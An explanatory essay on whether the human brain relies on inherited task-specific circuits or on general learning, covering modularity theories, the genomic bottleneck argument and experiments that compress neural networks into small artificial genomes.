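# Does the human brain rely on built-in task knowledge or on general learning?

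## The two positions and what they disagree about

Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence have long disagreed about how much of human ability evolution built into the brain and how much each person learns. One example is face recognition, which nearly everyone does at a glance and hardly anyone can explain. Some people lose this ability after a brain injury while the rest of their mind works normally, a condition called prosopagnosia, or face blindness.

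According to the evolved modularity view, natural selection gave the brain circuitry for faces because human ancestors needed to tell kin, allies and enemies apart. That circuitry develops in every normal child, and experience mostly determines which faces the child knows. According to the universal learner view, a child starts life with machinery for learning almost anything, and face circuitry forms because the child sees faces all day and much depends on telling them apart. In this view, the same tissue would have become good at something else if it had received different input.

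The disagreement matters in practice to anyone building an AI, because the AI has to get whatever evolution put into the brain from its design, its data or a large amount of computation.

### Neurons, parameters and learning

A neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals from other neurons across small junctions called synapses. Each signal shifts the voltage inside the cell, and if the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires. A pulse then runs down its long fibre and releases chemicals at its synapses with other neurons. Jacob Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, gives round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses for a human brain, or about a thousand synapses per neuron. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the receiving cell, and some make it less likely to fire. How the brain interprets an image on the retina depends on which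 neurons connect to which, and how strongly.

An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely based on the brain. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that correspond most closely to the strengths of synapses.

A learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes the parameters. One simple rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Most current AI systems use some form of gradient descent. The training program measures the error in the network's output, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, and moves every parameter a small step in that direction. It is an open question whether brains do anything comparable. Cannell thinks they must do something similar, but he regards the standard version as biologically implausible.

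A learning rule and a set of examples do not settle what a learner will conclude. Suppose a child has met an aunt three times, and each time she was in the same kitchen and wearing glasses. The child could conclude that the aunt is the woman with glasses, whoever stands in that kitchen, or the woman with a particular set of eyes, nose and mouth. All three fit everything the child has seen. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of these generalisations before the data have ruled out the others. Cannell calls roughly the same thing a "prior". Because examples alone never single out one generalisation, every learner has some inductive bias, and nobody in this debate can coherently hold that the brain starts with nothing.

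### The evolved modularity view

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made "module" a technical term with his book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module. A module deals with a narrow range of inputs, runs automatically and fast, produces fairly simple outputs, keeps its intermediate steps out of consciousness, occupies fixed circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. It is also "encapsulated", meaning that it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind, and Fodor thought this mark close to essential. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other with arrowheads pointing outwards, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

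A system counts as a module if it has most of these marks. Fodor found them in perception and language, and he listed face recognition as a likely module. He did not find them in the processes people use to form beliefs or decide what to do. His modularity is therefore compatible with a large general-purpose reasoner that works on information from specialised senses.

Evolutionary psychologists dropped that limit. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1993) observe that an environment does not by itself determine what an animal should do. Dung is food and a place for young to grow for a dung fly, but a source of disease for a person, so the difference in behaviour must come from a difference in circuits. They argue that natural selection is the only evolutionary force that can build such complex circuits, and that it builds them only for adaptive problems, which are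 problems that recurred throughout a species' history and whose solution affected how many offspring individuals left. Examples include recognising faces, acquiring a language and finding the way home. On this account, people handle mathematics and driving, which are not adaptive problems, with circuits that selection shaped for other purposes.

The argument so far doesn't exclude a general learner, which selection might well have favoured if it solved the recurring problems well enough. To exclude one, defenders of the argument must also show that different problems call for different machinery. Duchaine, Cosmides and Tooby, in *Evolutionary psychology and the brain*, quote a comparison between a general-purpose learning process and a general-purpose sense organ. Animals have separate eyes and ears because light and sound pose different problems, and the comparison suggests there is no more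 reason to expect a single process for all learning. They also draw on the psychologist Charles Gallistel's studies of ants, bees and pigeons, which in their account show a separate computation behind each kind of learning. A desert ant uses the position of the sun and the time of day to work out the distance and direction of a food source from the nest, a calculation that would be useless for learning grammar. Defenders also argue that specialised circuits are more efficient, so an animal relying on general methods would have lost out to its rivals.

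The insect cases show convincingly that evolution can build a learning system for one task, but they do not show how much of the human brain consists of such systems.

Tooby and Cosmides describe the brain as organised around a narrow and identifiable set of biological problems, and expect neuroscientists to get a list of these problems from evolutionary biology. The philosopher David Buller says their school is committed to "hundreds or thousands" of genetically specified modules. *Modularity in cognition* lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *How the Mind Works* (1997) brought these ideas to a wide public, among those who extended modules to reasoning, judgement and decision making. This extension is called massive modularity. Dan Sperber, one of its first proponents, calls his own version extremist in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001).

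The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives the most careful statement of the modular position in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*. He sets aside Fodor's list and starts from the loosest everyday sense of "module", a functional part that can be isolated, as when a hi-fi owner can have the tape deck without the CD player. Modules in this sense may be clumsy assemblies of older parts and may share components. Most of the modules Carruthers has in mind are learning systems, such as one that acquires the grammar of whatever language surrounds a child, so he rejects the common idea that evolved modules leave little room for learning. He also allows that some of them run the same algorithm. For example, the systems that learn vocabulary and extract the shapes of objects might both perform Bayesian inference, revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in.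 They would still be separate modules, because each takes in a particular kind of data and produces a particular kind of result.

In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers places Fodor at the minimal end of a spectrum of views on how modular the mind is. He places himself well along it, holding that the mind is "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

### The universal learner view

Cosmides and Tooby argue against what they call the Standard Social Science Model. As they portray them, its adherents think that the mind consists of a few general mechanisms, such as "learning" or "intelligence", and that all its specific content comes from the outside world. Cannell's later essay, published on the web forum Less Wrong, takes a similar position but describes it in more mechanistic terms. He presents it as a combination of other researchers' proposals and draws on machine learning,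 where a few simple learning procedures, run on fast hardware, had begun to outperform hand-built systems at vision and speech.

Cannell's claim is that all significant mental algorithms are learned. His list of exceptions is short, but it matters a good deal:

- the machinery for learning and for reward, which he concedes is somewhat complicated;
- the rough initial architecture of the brain;
- a small library of simple innate circuits, which he compares to a computer's operating system.

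Cannell defines an untrained universal learner by a prior over possible models of the world, an initial utility function (a measure of how good any outcome is) and a learning algorithm. Before it had any experience, such a machine would contain a little code for learning and a great deal of storage filled with noise. This is close to what Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls learning from scratch. Cannell admits that the prior could include any innate ability, but he expects it to be tiny compared with what the machine goes on to learn. Elsewhere in the essay he says that, measured by information, the adult mind is 99.999% a cultural construct. He offers no calculation for that number, so it is better read as a statement of confidence than as an estimate.

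Carruthers's version of the modular view is closer to Cannell's position than Cannell suggests when he describes the two views as almost complete opposites. Carruthers's modules learn, sometimes with a shared algorithm, and Cannell's general learner has some innate circuits and develops specialised regions. Both descriptions could fit a patch of cortex that runs a common learning rule on visual input. They still disagree about why that patch handles faces. Carruthers would expect natural selection to have prepared a system for that kind of input and output, whereas Cannell would expect the patch to have learned about faces from the images it received.

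### Two senses of "chaotic"

Procedures that form through small adjustments to a vast number of synapses can be called "chaotic" in the ordinary sense of tangled and undesigned. Thousands of connections may each contribute a little to recognising a face, and the same connections may help with other things.

Mathematicians and physicists use "chaotic" in a different sense, for a system in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially with time, so that long-range prediction fails however good the measurements are. Whether a system is chaotic in this sense is independent of how tangled it is. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, has only two moving parts but is chaotic. A trained network that puts names to faces is very tangled, yet adding a little noise to the photograph usually doesn't change its answer.

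*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that real brains show both chaotic and regular dynamics. Neurons in a rabbit's olfactory bulb, which processes smells, normally fire chaotically and settle into a regular rhythm when the animal meets a smell it has learned. Researchers still dispute whether the irregularity in recordings of the whole brain in its normal state is chaos or noise. These findings don't favour either position on where abilities come from, because an inherited circuit can have chaotic dynamics and a learned one can be steady. Only the everyday sense of "chaotic", meaning tangled and undesigned, bears on the dispute.

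### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument goes wrong because "innate", "task-specific" and "modular" slide into one another.

A trait is innate if it develops without the person learning it from relevant experience. It can appear after birth, as adult teeth do, and it can depend on the environment. Fodor's innate systems, for example, need outside events to trigger them but are not learned from those events. Task-specific structure is narrower, meaning wiring or content that is present without relevant experience and serves one kind of problem, such as recognising faces. A mind or brain is "modular", in Carruthers's loose sense, if its parts do distinct jobs and one can fail while the others keep working. Those parts can be innate or learned.

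The disagreement involves three separate questions: how much information a brain inherits, whether that information is specific to tasks, and whether the adult brain is modular. The answer to one need not determine the answers to the others, as a few imaginary brains show.

| Imaginary brain | Inherited information | Specific to tasks? | Modular in the adult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many circuits, each built for one adaptive problem | Much | Yes | Yes |
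| Elaborate learning machinery that divides itself into specialised regions | Much | No | Yes |
| Simple learner whose skills stay spread across the whole network | Little | No | No |
| Simple learner with one built-in pull towards faces | Little | Yes, in one respect | Could go either way |

The most common mistake is to infer from specialized modules in the adult brain that task-specific knowledge is inherited. A commenter on Cannell's essay made this mistake, citing face blindness as evidence for evolved modules. Cannell replied that damaging hardware also damages the software on it, wherever that software came from. He is right that selective damage alone cannot show whether a module was inherited or learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists disorders of reading and writing alongside face blindness as selective impairments, yet writing is only about five thousand years old.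 That is too recent for natural selection to have built a circuit for it, though selection may have built the visual mechanisms that reading uses.

If the universal learner view is correct, the genome builds one large learning algorithm, which produces a trained model as the animal gains experience. That model might or might not divide into neat parts, but a general learner would have produced it either way. On the evolved modularity view, the genome builds separate algorithms from the outset, such as one for how objects move, another for living things and another for social relations, each with some learning inside it. Carruthers makes the same distinction from the other side of the debate. He asks whether the mind is modular, and treats it as a further question whether selection made it so or whether general learning produced the modules in each individual.

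The amount of genetic information about the brain is also distinct from how specific that information is to particular tasks. A sophisticated learning rule could take up a lot of the genome without favouring any task, and Cannell thinks that most of the genetic information about the brain specifies learning machinery and the associated reward circuits. An instruction to look at anything with two dark spots above a third would need very little genetic information but would be specific to faces. Specificity also comes in degrees. Sperber asks whether the inherited dispositions cover broad domains, such as everyday physics and psychology, or ones as narrow as a fear of snakes. Someone could accept the broad dispositions and think the narrow ones far-fetched.

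### Where evolution can store information

If a brain inherits information, the information has to sit somewhere. There are four main places for it:

- The initial wiring. Genes can guide particular neurons towards particular partners, so that a circuit works before any experience. A detector that responded to the first face a baby ever saw would be an example.
- The architecture and the learning rule. Genes influence which regions exist, how large they are, how they connect and how their synapses change. None of this has to refer to faces, but a region that receives the retina's output and links neighbouring points of the image already has an inductive bias suited to seeing.
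- Drives and rewards. A baby who enjoys looking at faces will collect a great many examples of them. Cannell's own illustration is taste: infants start with basic detectors and a simple scale of good and bad, which feedback from digestion and mood then refines, until some of them grow up to like coffee and beer.
- The timing of development. Genes can influence when a system matures and when it is most open to change. Children everywhere produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24, on the schedule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

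The Müller-Lyer illusion shows how the effect of experience can depend on its timing. A 1966 study found that adults in Western cultures were more susceptible to the illusion than adults elsewhere, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were almost immune. The philosopher Robert McCauley and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich take such results as evidence against an innate visual system, but add that culture seems to have its effect only during a critical stage of childhood. If so, experience determines how susceptible people become, but inheritance may still determine when experience can have this effect.

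Each of these places has a counterpart in an artificial network. The engineer chooses the parameters' starting values, the design of the network and its training procedure, the training objective, and the order of the training examples.

Cannell places nearly all of the brain's innate information in its architecture, learning rule and reward, and very little in its initial wiring. Evolutionary psychologists argue for a good deal of task-specific wiring, but they also focus on motivation. Carruthers, for example, proposes a network of evolved systems for producing new desires. Both camps therefore accept innate drives and disagree mostly about how many there are and how detailed they are. They disagree most about the initial wiring, which would also take up the most space in a genome of limited size, because the genome would have to specify the connections of every ready-made circuit.

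## How much of a brain the genome can specify

The human genome is small compared with the number of connections in a human brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome holds the wiring behind it in compressed form. The mismatch can also seem to support the universal learner view, because experience would have to supply any wiring that the genome has no room for.

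### The counting argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever a child inherits about the wiring of its brain comes through the genome.
2. The human genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits.
3. A list of every connection in the brain would take more than 10¹⁵ bits, or a million billion.
4. The genome therefore cannot contain such a list, and whatever it specifies about the wiring must take the form of much shorter rules.

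The first premise is an approximation. An egg cell also passes on proteins and other molecules, and the womb influences development, but neither seems able to carry enough detail about the brain's wiring to change the conclusion.

For the second premise, the genome's capacity can be measured in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each position in the genome holds one of four chemical letters, so it takes two bits to specify. A human genome has about 3 billion positions and can therefore hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes at eight bits to the byte. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give the same maximum. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, put it at about 700 megabytes, and Zador rounds it up to 1 gigabyte.

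The figure of 3 gigabytes, which is also sometimes given, is four times too high. It counts a whole byte, or eight bits, for each base pair, as a plain text file of the sequence would, but a base pair has only four possibilities and so needs only two bits. Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

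For the third premise, Zador uses the same round figures as Cannell, 100 billion neurons with a thousand synapses each. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, or 37 yes-or-no questions, because 2³⁷ is roughly 100 billion. Listing the target of all 100 trillion synapses would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if it did nothing except describe the brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) make a similar estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They estimate that it has about 10 billion neurons and that specifying their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to 1 million times the genome's capacity.

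These figures are rough, but no reasonable change to them would make the list fit in the genome. If each neuron could connect only to its 10,000 nearest neighbours, each entry would take 13 bits instead of 37, but the total would still exceed 10¹⁵ bits. Zador's count also leaves out the strengths of the synapses, which would add a few bits to each entry. He mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of the human one, but even that would be too small by a factor of about 15,000.

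The worm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough to list every connection between its neurons, though that doesn't mean the genome does so. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and Zador reports that the wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. A table with a row and a column for each neuron, and one bit in each cell to mark whether the two connect, takes about 91,000 bits. Shuvaev and colleagues put the worm's genome at about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits, which is more than two thousand times the size of the table. A human has about 30 times as much DNA as the worm and 300 million times as many neurons.

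### How much of the genome carries information

The genome has a capacity of 750 megabytes, but much of the sequence may carry nothing useful. Peck and Waxman report that at least 7% of the human genome is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there typically make a person less likely to survive and reproduce. That 7% is about 50 megabytes, or the text of about 80 average-length English books. Hledík and colleagues cite a figure of less than 15% for the share under detectable selection, which is at most about 110 megabytes. Either amount has to cover the whole body, not just the brain.

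Peck and Waxman give the 49-megabyte figure only to show that the method behind it is unreliable. They use a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and picks up beneficial mutations until no single change would help. If the effect of each letter depends on all the others, a genome of 5 million letters stops improving after about 17 mutations. Any single change would then be harmful, so every position counts as being under selection and the method gives 10 million bits, although selection has altered only about 17 letters and the rest are still random. Genes interact less than this in real genomes, but interactions between genes are everywhere in living things, so the method can badly overstate how much information selection has put into the genome.

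Hledík and colleagues say the 49-megabyte estimate could be too high or too low. DNA under selection probably holds less than two bits per base pair, because several different sequences would do the same job. But DNA with no detectable selection could still hold a good deal of information in total, if selection acts weakly on a very large number of positions. The estimate is therefore best read as a rough order of magnitude.

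Another way to tighten the bound is to estimate how fast selection can put information into a genome. Robert Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends a limit that he first derived in 1995. He measures the information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit of information about eye colour than a species split evenly between blue and brown. His limit is about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, where *N* is the average number of offspring per mating pair. If each pair has four offspring and two survive on average to replace their parents, selection keeps half the offspring and can add about one bit per generation.

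Only part of that bit goes to the brain. Worden supposes a tenth of a bit per generation over the 100 million or so generations since animals first had complex brains. That gives an approximate upper limit of 10 million bits, a little over one megabyte, on the information in any animal's brain design. The human brain's rapid growth happened in the last 2 million years, less than 1% of that history, so he concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. He thinks the human brain mostly has more of the same circuits that theirs have. If he is right, selection has had little opportunity to build a large set of modules that only humans have.

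But Worden's limit is not well established, and he concedes that his proof is not rigorous. The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, sexual reproduction lets a population gain a number of bits per generation on the order of the square root of the genome's size, which could be 10,000 for humans. Worden objects that the model treats fitness as a simple sum of contributions from separate letters of the genome. In a cell, one broken enzyme can ruin a whole chain of chemical reactions, however good the other enzymes are. This is a fair objection to MacKay's model, but it doesn't establish Worden's limit.

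Hledík and colleagues later proved a more general bound, which is looser than Worden's by a factor of the population size. They measure information by how much selection changes the outcome of a population's evolution. The most information that can accumulate in a generation is proportional to the population size multiplied by a measure of how much individuals differ in fitness. Earlier derivations gave stricter limits because they assumed strong selection and left out chance. If only carriers of a new gene variant can breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, but most of that selection only speeds up the change. Weak selection on many positions in the genome at once produces much more information for the same overall difference in fitness.

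With an effective population of 10,000 and modest differences in fitness, their bound allows about 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. They consider this unlikely, because some selection was surely strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains. The actual rate could fall anywhere in a wide range, so the speed of selection doesn't give a reliable bound tighter than the size of the genome.

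| Quantity | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| List of all connections in the brain (Zador) | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 460 terabytes |
| List of connections in the cortex (Shuvaev and colleagues) | at least 10¹⁵ | 125 terabytes |
| Capacity of the human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 750 megabytes |
| Share under purifying selection, by simple counting (Peck and Waxman) | at least 4 × 10⁸ | 49 megabytes |
| Design of any animal brain, if the speed limit holds (Worden) | about 10⁷ | 1.25 megabytes |

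### Rules in place of a list

On any of these estimates, the genome does not contain a list of the brain's connections. It could still specify task-specific wiring, because useful wiring need not be arbitrary and may have a description much shorter than the full list.

A short rule can specify a lot of wiring. In Zador's simplest example, each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, and this rule can wire a grid of any size. Real nervous systems use richer rules. Growing nerve fibres can find their targets by chemical markers on the surfaces of other cells, and many brain regions repeat one pattern of connections. These rules explain how a small genome can wire a large brain, but as Shuvaev and colleagues point out, copies of a standard unit do not by themselves enable a spider to build a web.

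Zador also offers a stranger rule, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule takes a few lines to state and specifies a very complex network. But finding that network requires a search, and the search is a learning process. A short description can therefore specify either a finished circuit or a procedure that will produce one through experience, and we can't tell from the genome's length which of these it contains.

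Zador expects finished circuits for evolutionary reasons. He imagines a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and a competitor that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, the first species wins because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it leads to a higher final level or when the environment changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, for example, but it has to learn where the groves are. In a simple simulation by Shuvaev and colleagues, an individual's chance of survival depended on how accurately it performed a task. Within several dozen generations, individuals that performed well at birth replaced those that had to learn everything. Shuvaev and colleagues note that the model doesn't explain why mammals stay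 helpless for so long after birth, which limits its use for questions about humans.

In Zador's account, two nested processes shape an animal's brain. Evolution adjusts the genome over generations, and learning adjusts the synapses within a lifetime. He thinks calling an artificial network's training "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate as calling it "supervised learning", because a network that starts with random parameters has to get from its training data what an animal gets from both processes. He also suggests that the bottleneck created by the genome's limited capacity may be useful, because a genome that cannot store every detail of a circuit has to store general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

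### Generating a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested these ideas on artificial networks by asking whether a short description could produce a network that performs a particular task before any training.

Their method uses a large network that does the task and a much smaller one that represents the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, which they compare to the molecular tags on a cell. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons produces all the connection strengths in the large network. The small network has far too few parameters to memorise these values one by one, so it can reproduce them only if they follow some pattern in the labels.

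Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The researchers give the large network random parameters and train it briefly on the task. For handwritten digits, they use 10,000 images in each round.
2. They train the small network to predict the large network's parameters from the pairs of labels.
3. They replace the large network's parameters with these predictions, which gives them the "newborn" network of the next generation.
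4. They train the newborn network briefly on the task and go back to the second step, for 500 rounds in all.

With a deeper network this failed at first, because an untrained small network produced large networks too poor to learn anything. The researchers solved this by blending the predictions in gradually, so that the early rounds relied mostly on the large network's own parameters.

They want to minimise *J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *λH*(*G*), where *G* is the artificial genome, *E*₀ is the error of the newborn network before it has any training of its own, *H* is the size of the genome, and *λ* sets the weight of genome size relative to error. In practice, they fix the size of the small network and minimise the error.

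The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, sorting small colour photographs into ten categories such as cats and airplanes, playing two video games, and making a simulated cheetah run. Each compression figure below is the number of parameters in the large network divided by the number in the small networks that generate it.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Performance before training | Fully trained |
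|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider (video game) | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Close to the trained score | – |
| Running cheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | – |

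A network with random parameters gets 10% on either image task, which is chance. Shuffling the generated parameters in the digit network also reduced its accuracy before training to 10%, so the arrangement of the values mattered as well as their overall spread. In BeamRider, performance stayed good up to about 3,500-fold compression. The cheetah's network was small to begin with and was compressed only 4.9-fold.

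The evidence that compression extracts general rules is mixed. Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network trained on digits to initialise another that had to recognise clothing. The second network learned somewhat more slowly than one with random initial parameters, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Transfer from colour photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. Copying the full trained network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed version did just as well with 92 times fewer parameters to pass on. The compressed version learned faster than direct copying when they transferred only the first one or two layers, which handle simple features of an image. With the first layer alone, it reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes, against 4.8 for direct copying. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting with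 random parameters.

With ordinary training, the cheetah often moved forward in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back, but the compressed networks produced only conventional running. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, far faster than a full copy of the trained network. Zador predicted this kind of benefit. In the photograph task, however, the newborn network started further along the same learning curve and did not learn any faster.

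These results show that a small genome doesn't rule out task-specific wiring, because they include networks that perform a specific task at "birth" from a description hundreds of times shorter than the list of their connections. They don't show that the wiring of a human brain can be compressed enough, which would take a factor of 100,000 to a million. The experiments reached a few thousand at most. Shuvaev and colleagues reply that the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could be compressed much further. But that minimum is only what a genome needs to give each neuron its own label, and their experiments don't show whether a genome that small could produce a competent network.

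The training procedure also differs from evolution, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. It feeds what each large network learned back into the genome, whereas an animal's learning does not rewrite its DNA. It also uses gradient descent instead of natural selection. The experiments therefore show that compact descriptions of useful circuits exist, but not how easily evolution could find them.

The small networks behind the 76% result on colour photographs have 14,958 parameters in total, which take up about 60 kilobytes at the usual four bytes each. The 49 megabytes under purifying selection could hold about 800 descriptions of that size, and the 1.25 megabytes that Worden allows for a brain could hold about 20. These figures are not estimates of how many modules the brain has, because real circuits may need far more or far less information and the genome must also specify the rest of the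 body. They do bear on Buller's description of evolutionary psychologists as committed to hundreds or thousands of modules. The genome has room for hundreds of circuits of this size, but Worden's speed limit, if it holds, would make them hard to fit unless they shared most of their parts.

### Circuits from developmental rules

The small networks of Shuvaev and colleagues can combine two labels in almost any way, so they only loosely model how neurons choose partners. The preprint *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors* (Barabási and Beynon, 2021) uses a rule closer to biology. Each neuron expresses certain genes to certain degrees, and a table gives the strength of attraction between each pair of genes. Together these determine the wiring matrix *W* = *XOX*ᵀ, where *X* records how strongly each neuron expresses each gene and *O* is the table of attractions. An earlier version of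 the model had reproduced part of the wiring of *C. elegans*, so rules may describe even this worm's wiring, although its genome has room for a complete list of connections.

Barabási and Beynon trained the genes and the table of attractions rather than adjusting connections directly. They began with a simple network for recognizing handwritten digits, with 7,840 connections and no intermediate layer. Ordinary training brings this network to 93% accuracy. With one gene, the generated network got nearly 25% of the digits right. Five genes brought it above 80%, using half as many parameters as the network has connections. Nine genes matched the 93%, but they took 90% as many parameters as connections, so they hardly compressed the network.

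In a developing embryo, many genes are most active in one area and less active farther from it. The savings appeared when Barabási and Beynon added this spatial pattern to their model. They placed the neurons on a grid and made each gene's activity depend on distance from a centre, so that training had to set only each gene's position and spread. The same simple network then reached 80% accuracy with less than 2% of the parameters. A larger network with an intermediate layer reached 90% accuracy with less than 0.1% of the parameters, and still exceeded 80% when compressed 4,000-fold, to roughly 160 parameters. Under these spatial rules, the size of the description depends on the number of genes and layers, not on the number of neurons. A brain could therefore grow many times larger without needing a longer genome, at least for circuits that follow such rules.

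The preprint's compression figures are less impressive because handwritten digits are an easy task to compress. A simple network with 7,840 directly trained connections already scores 93% on them. Shuvaev and colleagues' large network has 80 times as many connections, most of which are hardly needed for the task. Their 322-fold compression leaves 1,973 parameters, only about four times fewer than the simple network has, for a similar score. A generic method with no biology in it, describing a network as a combination of random patterns, also did about as well as the spatial rules on the larger network.

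Networks wired by spatial rules transferred to a new task better than ordinary networks did. Barabási and Beynon trained networks on images of clothing, froze the first layer and retrained the rest on digits. An ordinary network scored below 70%, while networks with gene-based wiring scored 80–90%. When digits came first and clothing second, the scores were below 65% and 75–80%. Gene-based networks with no training on the first task also beat the ordinary network, though by less, so part of the advantage came from the spatial layout alone. Smooth spatial patterns apparently suit many kinds of images. The benefit therefore lies somewhere between task-specific structure and a general inductive bias for vision.

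### The genome as instructions for growth

All of these experiments unpack the artificial genome in a single step. Real development takes months or years, and some biologists think this makes the genome's length a poor guide to what it contains. In his book *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that the genome holds instructions for growth, and that the brain's wiring forms only as the brain grows. Each step depends on what earlier steps produced, so nobody could work out the finished wiring from the sequence without running the process. Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney likewise compare the genome to a generative model, a compact encoding from which development produces an organism, and reject the comparison to a blueprint.

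The objection is right about structure, because a short genome can produce a brain with intricate, specialised wiring at birth. Similarly, a computer program of a few lines can print the digits of pi indefinitely, and a reader who saw only the digits might think they contained an enormous amount of information. Worden makes the related point that there is no simple relationship between the information in a genome and the information in the body it produces.

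But growth does not remove the limit on how many different brains the genome can specify. A genome of 6 billion bits has 2 to the power of 6 billion possible versions. If the environment and the accidents of development stay the same, each version grows into one brain, so evolution cannot select among more brains than there are possible genomes. Accidents of development add detail to the wiring, but random detail contains no knowledge about faces or predators. The environment can add knowledge, and when it does this through experience, the process is learning.

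Growth also limits how finely evolution can adjust a circuit. Zador notes that learning can act on individual synapses, whereas evolution acts on them only indirectly, through the genome. A mutation that alters a wiring rule may change millions of connections at once, and selection keeps or discards those changes together, so it cannot strengthen a single synapse in the cortex without affecting others.

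The line between growing and learning is also blurred. Barabási and Beynon describe how nerve fibres from the eye form an orderly map in the brain. Graded chemical signals lay out a rough version, then competition between the fibres and spontaneous neural activity refine it before the eyes open. The genome can therefore use this spontaneous activity to shape a circuit that it has no room to specify in full.

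The amount of genetic information needed to specify an inherited ability thus depends on how well the ability fits the patterns that growth produces easily, such as smooth gradients, repeated units and maps that keep neighbouring points together. A preference for two dark spots above a third could require very little information. The vocabulary of a language would require much more, because the sounds of most words have no regular connection with their meanings, and a genome would have to store them almost one by one.

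## Whether the cortex runs one general learning procedure

A short genome could build a large cortex by repeating one learning circuit many times and letting experience train each copy. Its wiring rules could also prepare each region for a particular task before it learns. The cortex is a good place to test these possibilities because its regions handle tasks as different as seeing, speaking and planning, and because surgery or blindness can change the input a region receives.

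### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial network that starts with random parameters fits this definition. So does the hippocampus, a region that stores memories, because an animal can't benefit from recall until it has formed memories.

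One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that controls drives, does not do general learning, even though experience changes it. Winning fights strengthens a connection in this circuit, and a mouse with many wins becomes more aggressive. The genome specifies the whole behaviour except for one setting, which experience adjusts. Byrnes distinguishes this kind of adjustment from general learning by asking what would happen if the system were larger. A larger learning network would probably do better after training, but it is unclear what it would mean to enlarge a circuit that tracks wins.

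The definition of learning from scratch rules out useful content at the start but allows any amount of inherited design, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch. The cortex could therefore learn from scratch without running one general procedure, and the reverse is also possible.

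The definition is harder to apply to a brain than to a computer program, because a brain grows and learns at the same time. Byrnes allows that learning may begin in the womb, so a circuit that already works at birth doesn't refute him unless someone shows that no earlier activity trained it.

### The claim about 90% of the brain

Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch. He includes the cortex and the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex), which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which makes up about 10%. These rounded figures add up to 90%, slightly less than he claims. Most of what remains is the brainstem and hypothalamus, the core of what he calls the Steering Subsystem.

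Brain volume is a poor guide to how much behaviour is innate, because learned content needs a lot of storage while an innate reaction may need very little. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to another that makes the animal run. Byrnes criticises Zador for treating the whole brain as alike when he discusses innateness. Zador could be right that most animal behaviour is innate and Byrnes could still be right about the cortex, as long as the innate behaviour comes from outside the cortex.

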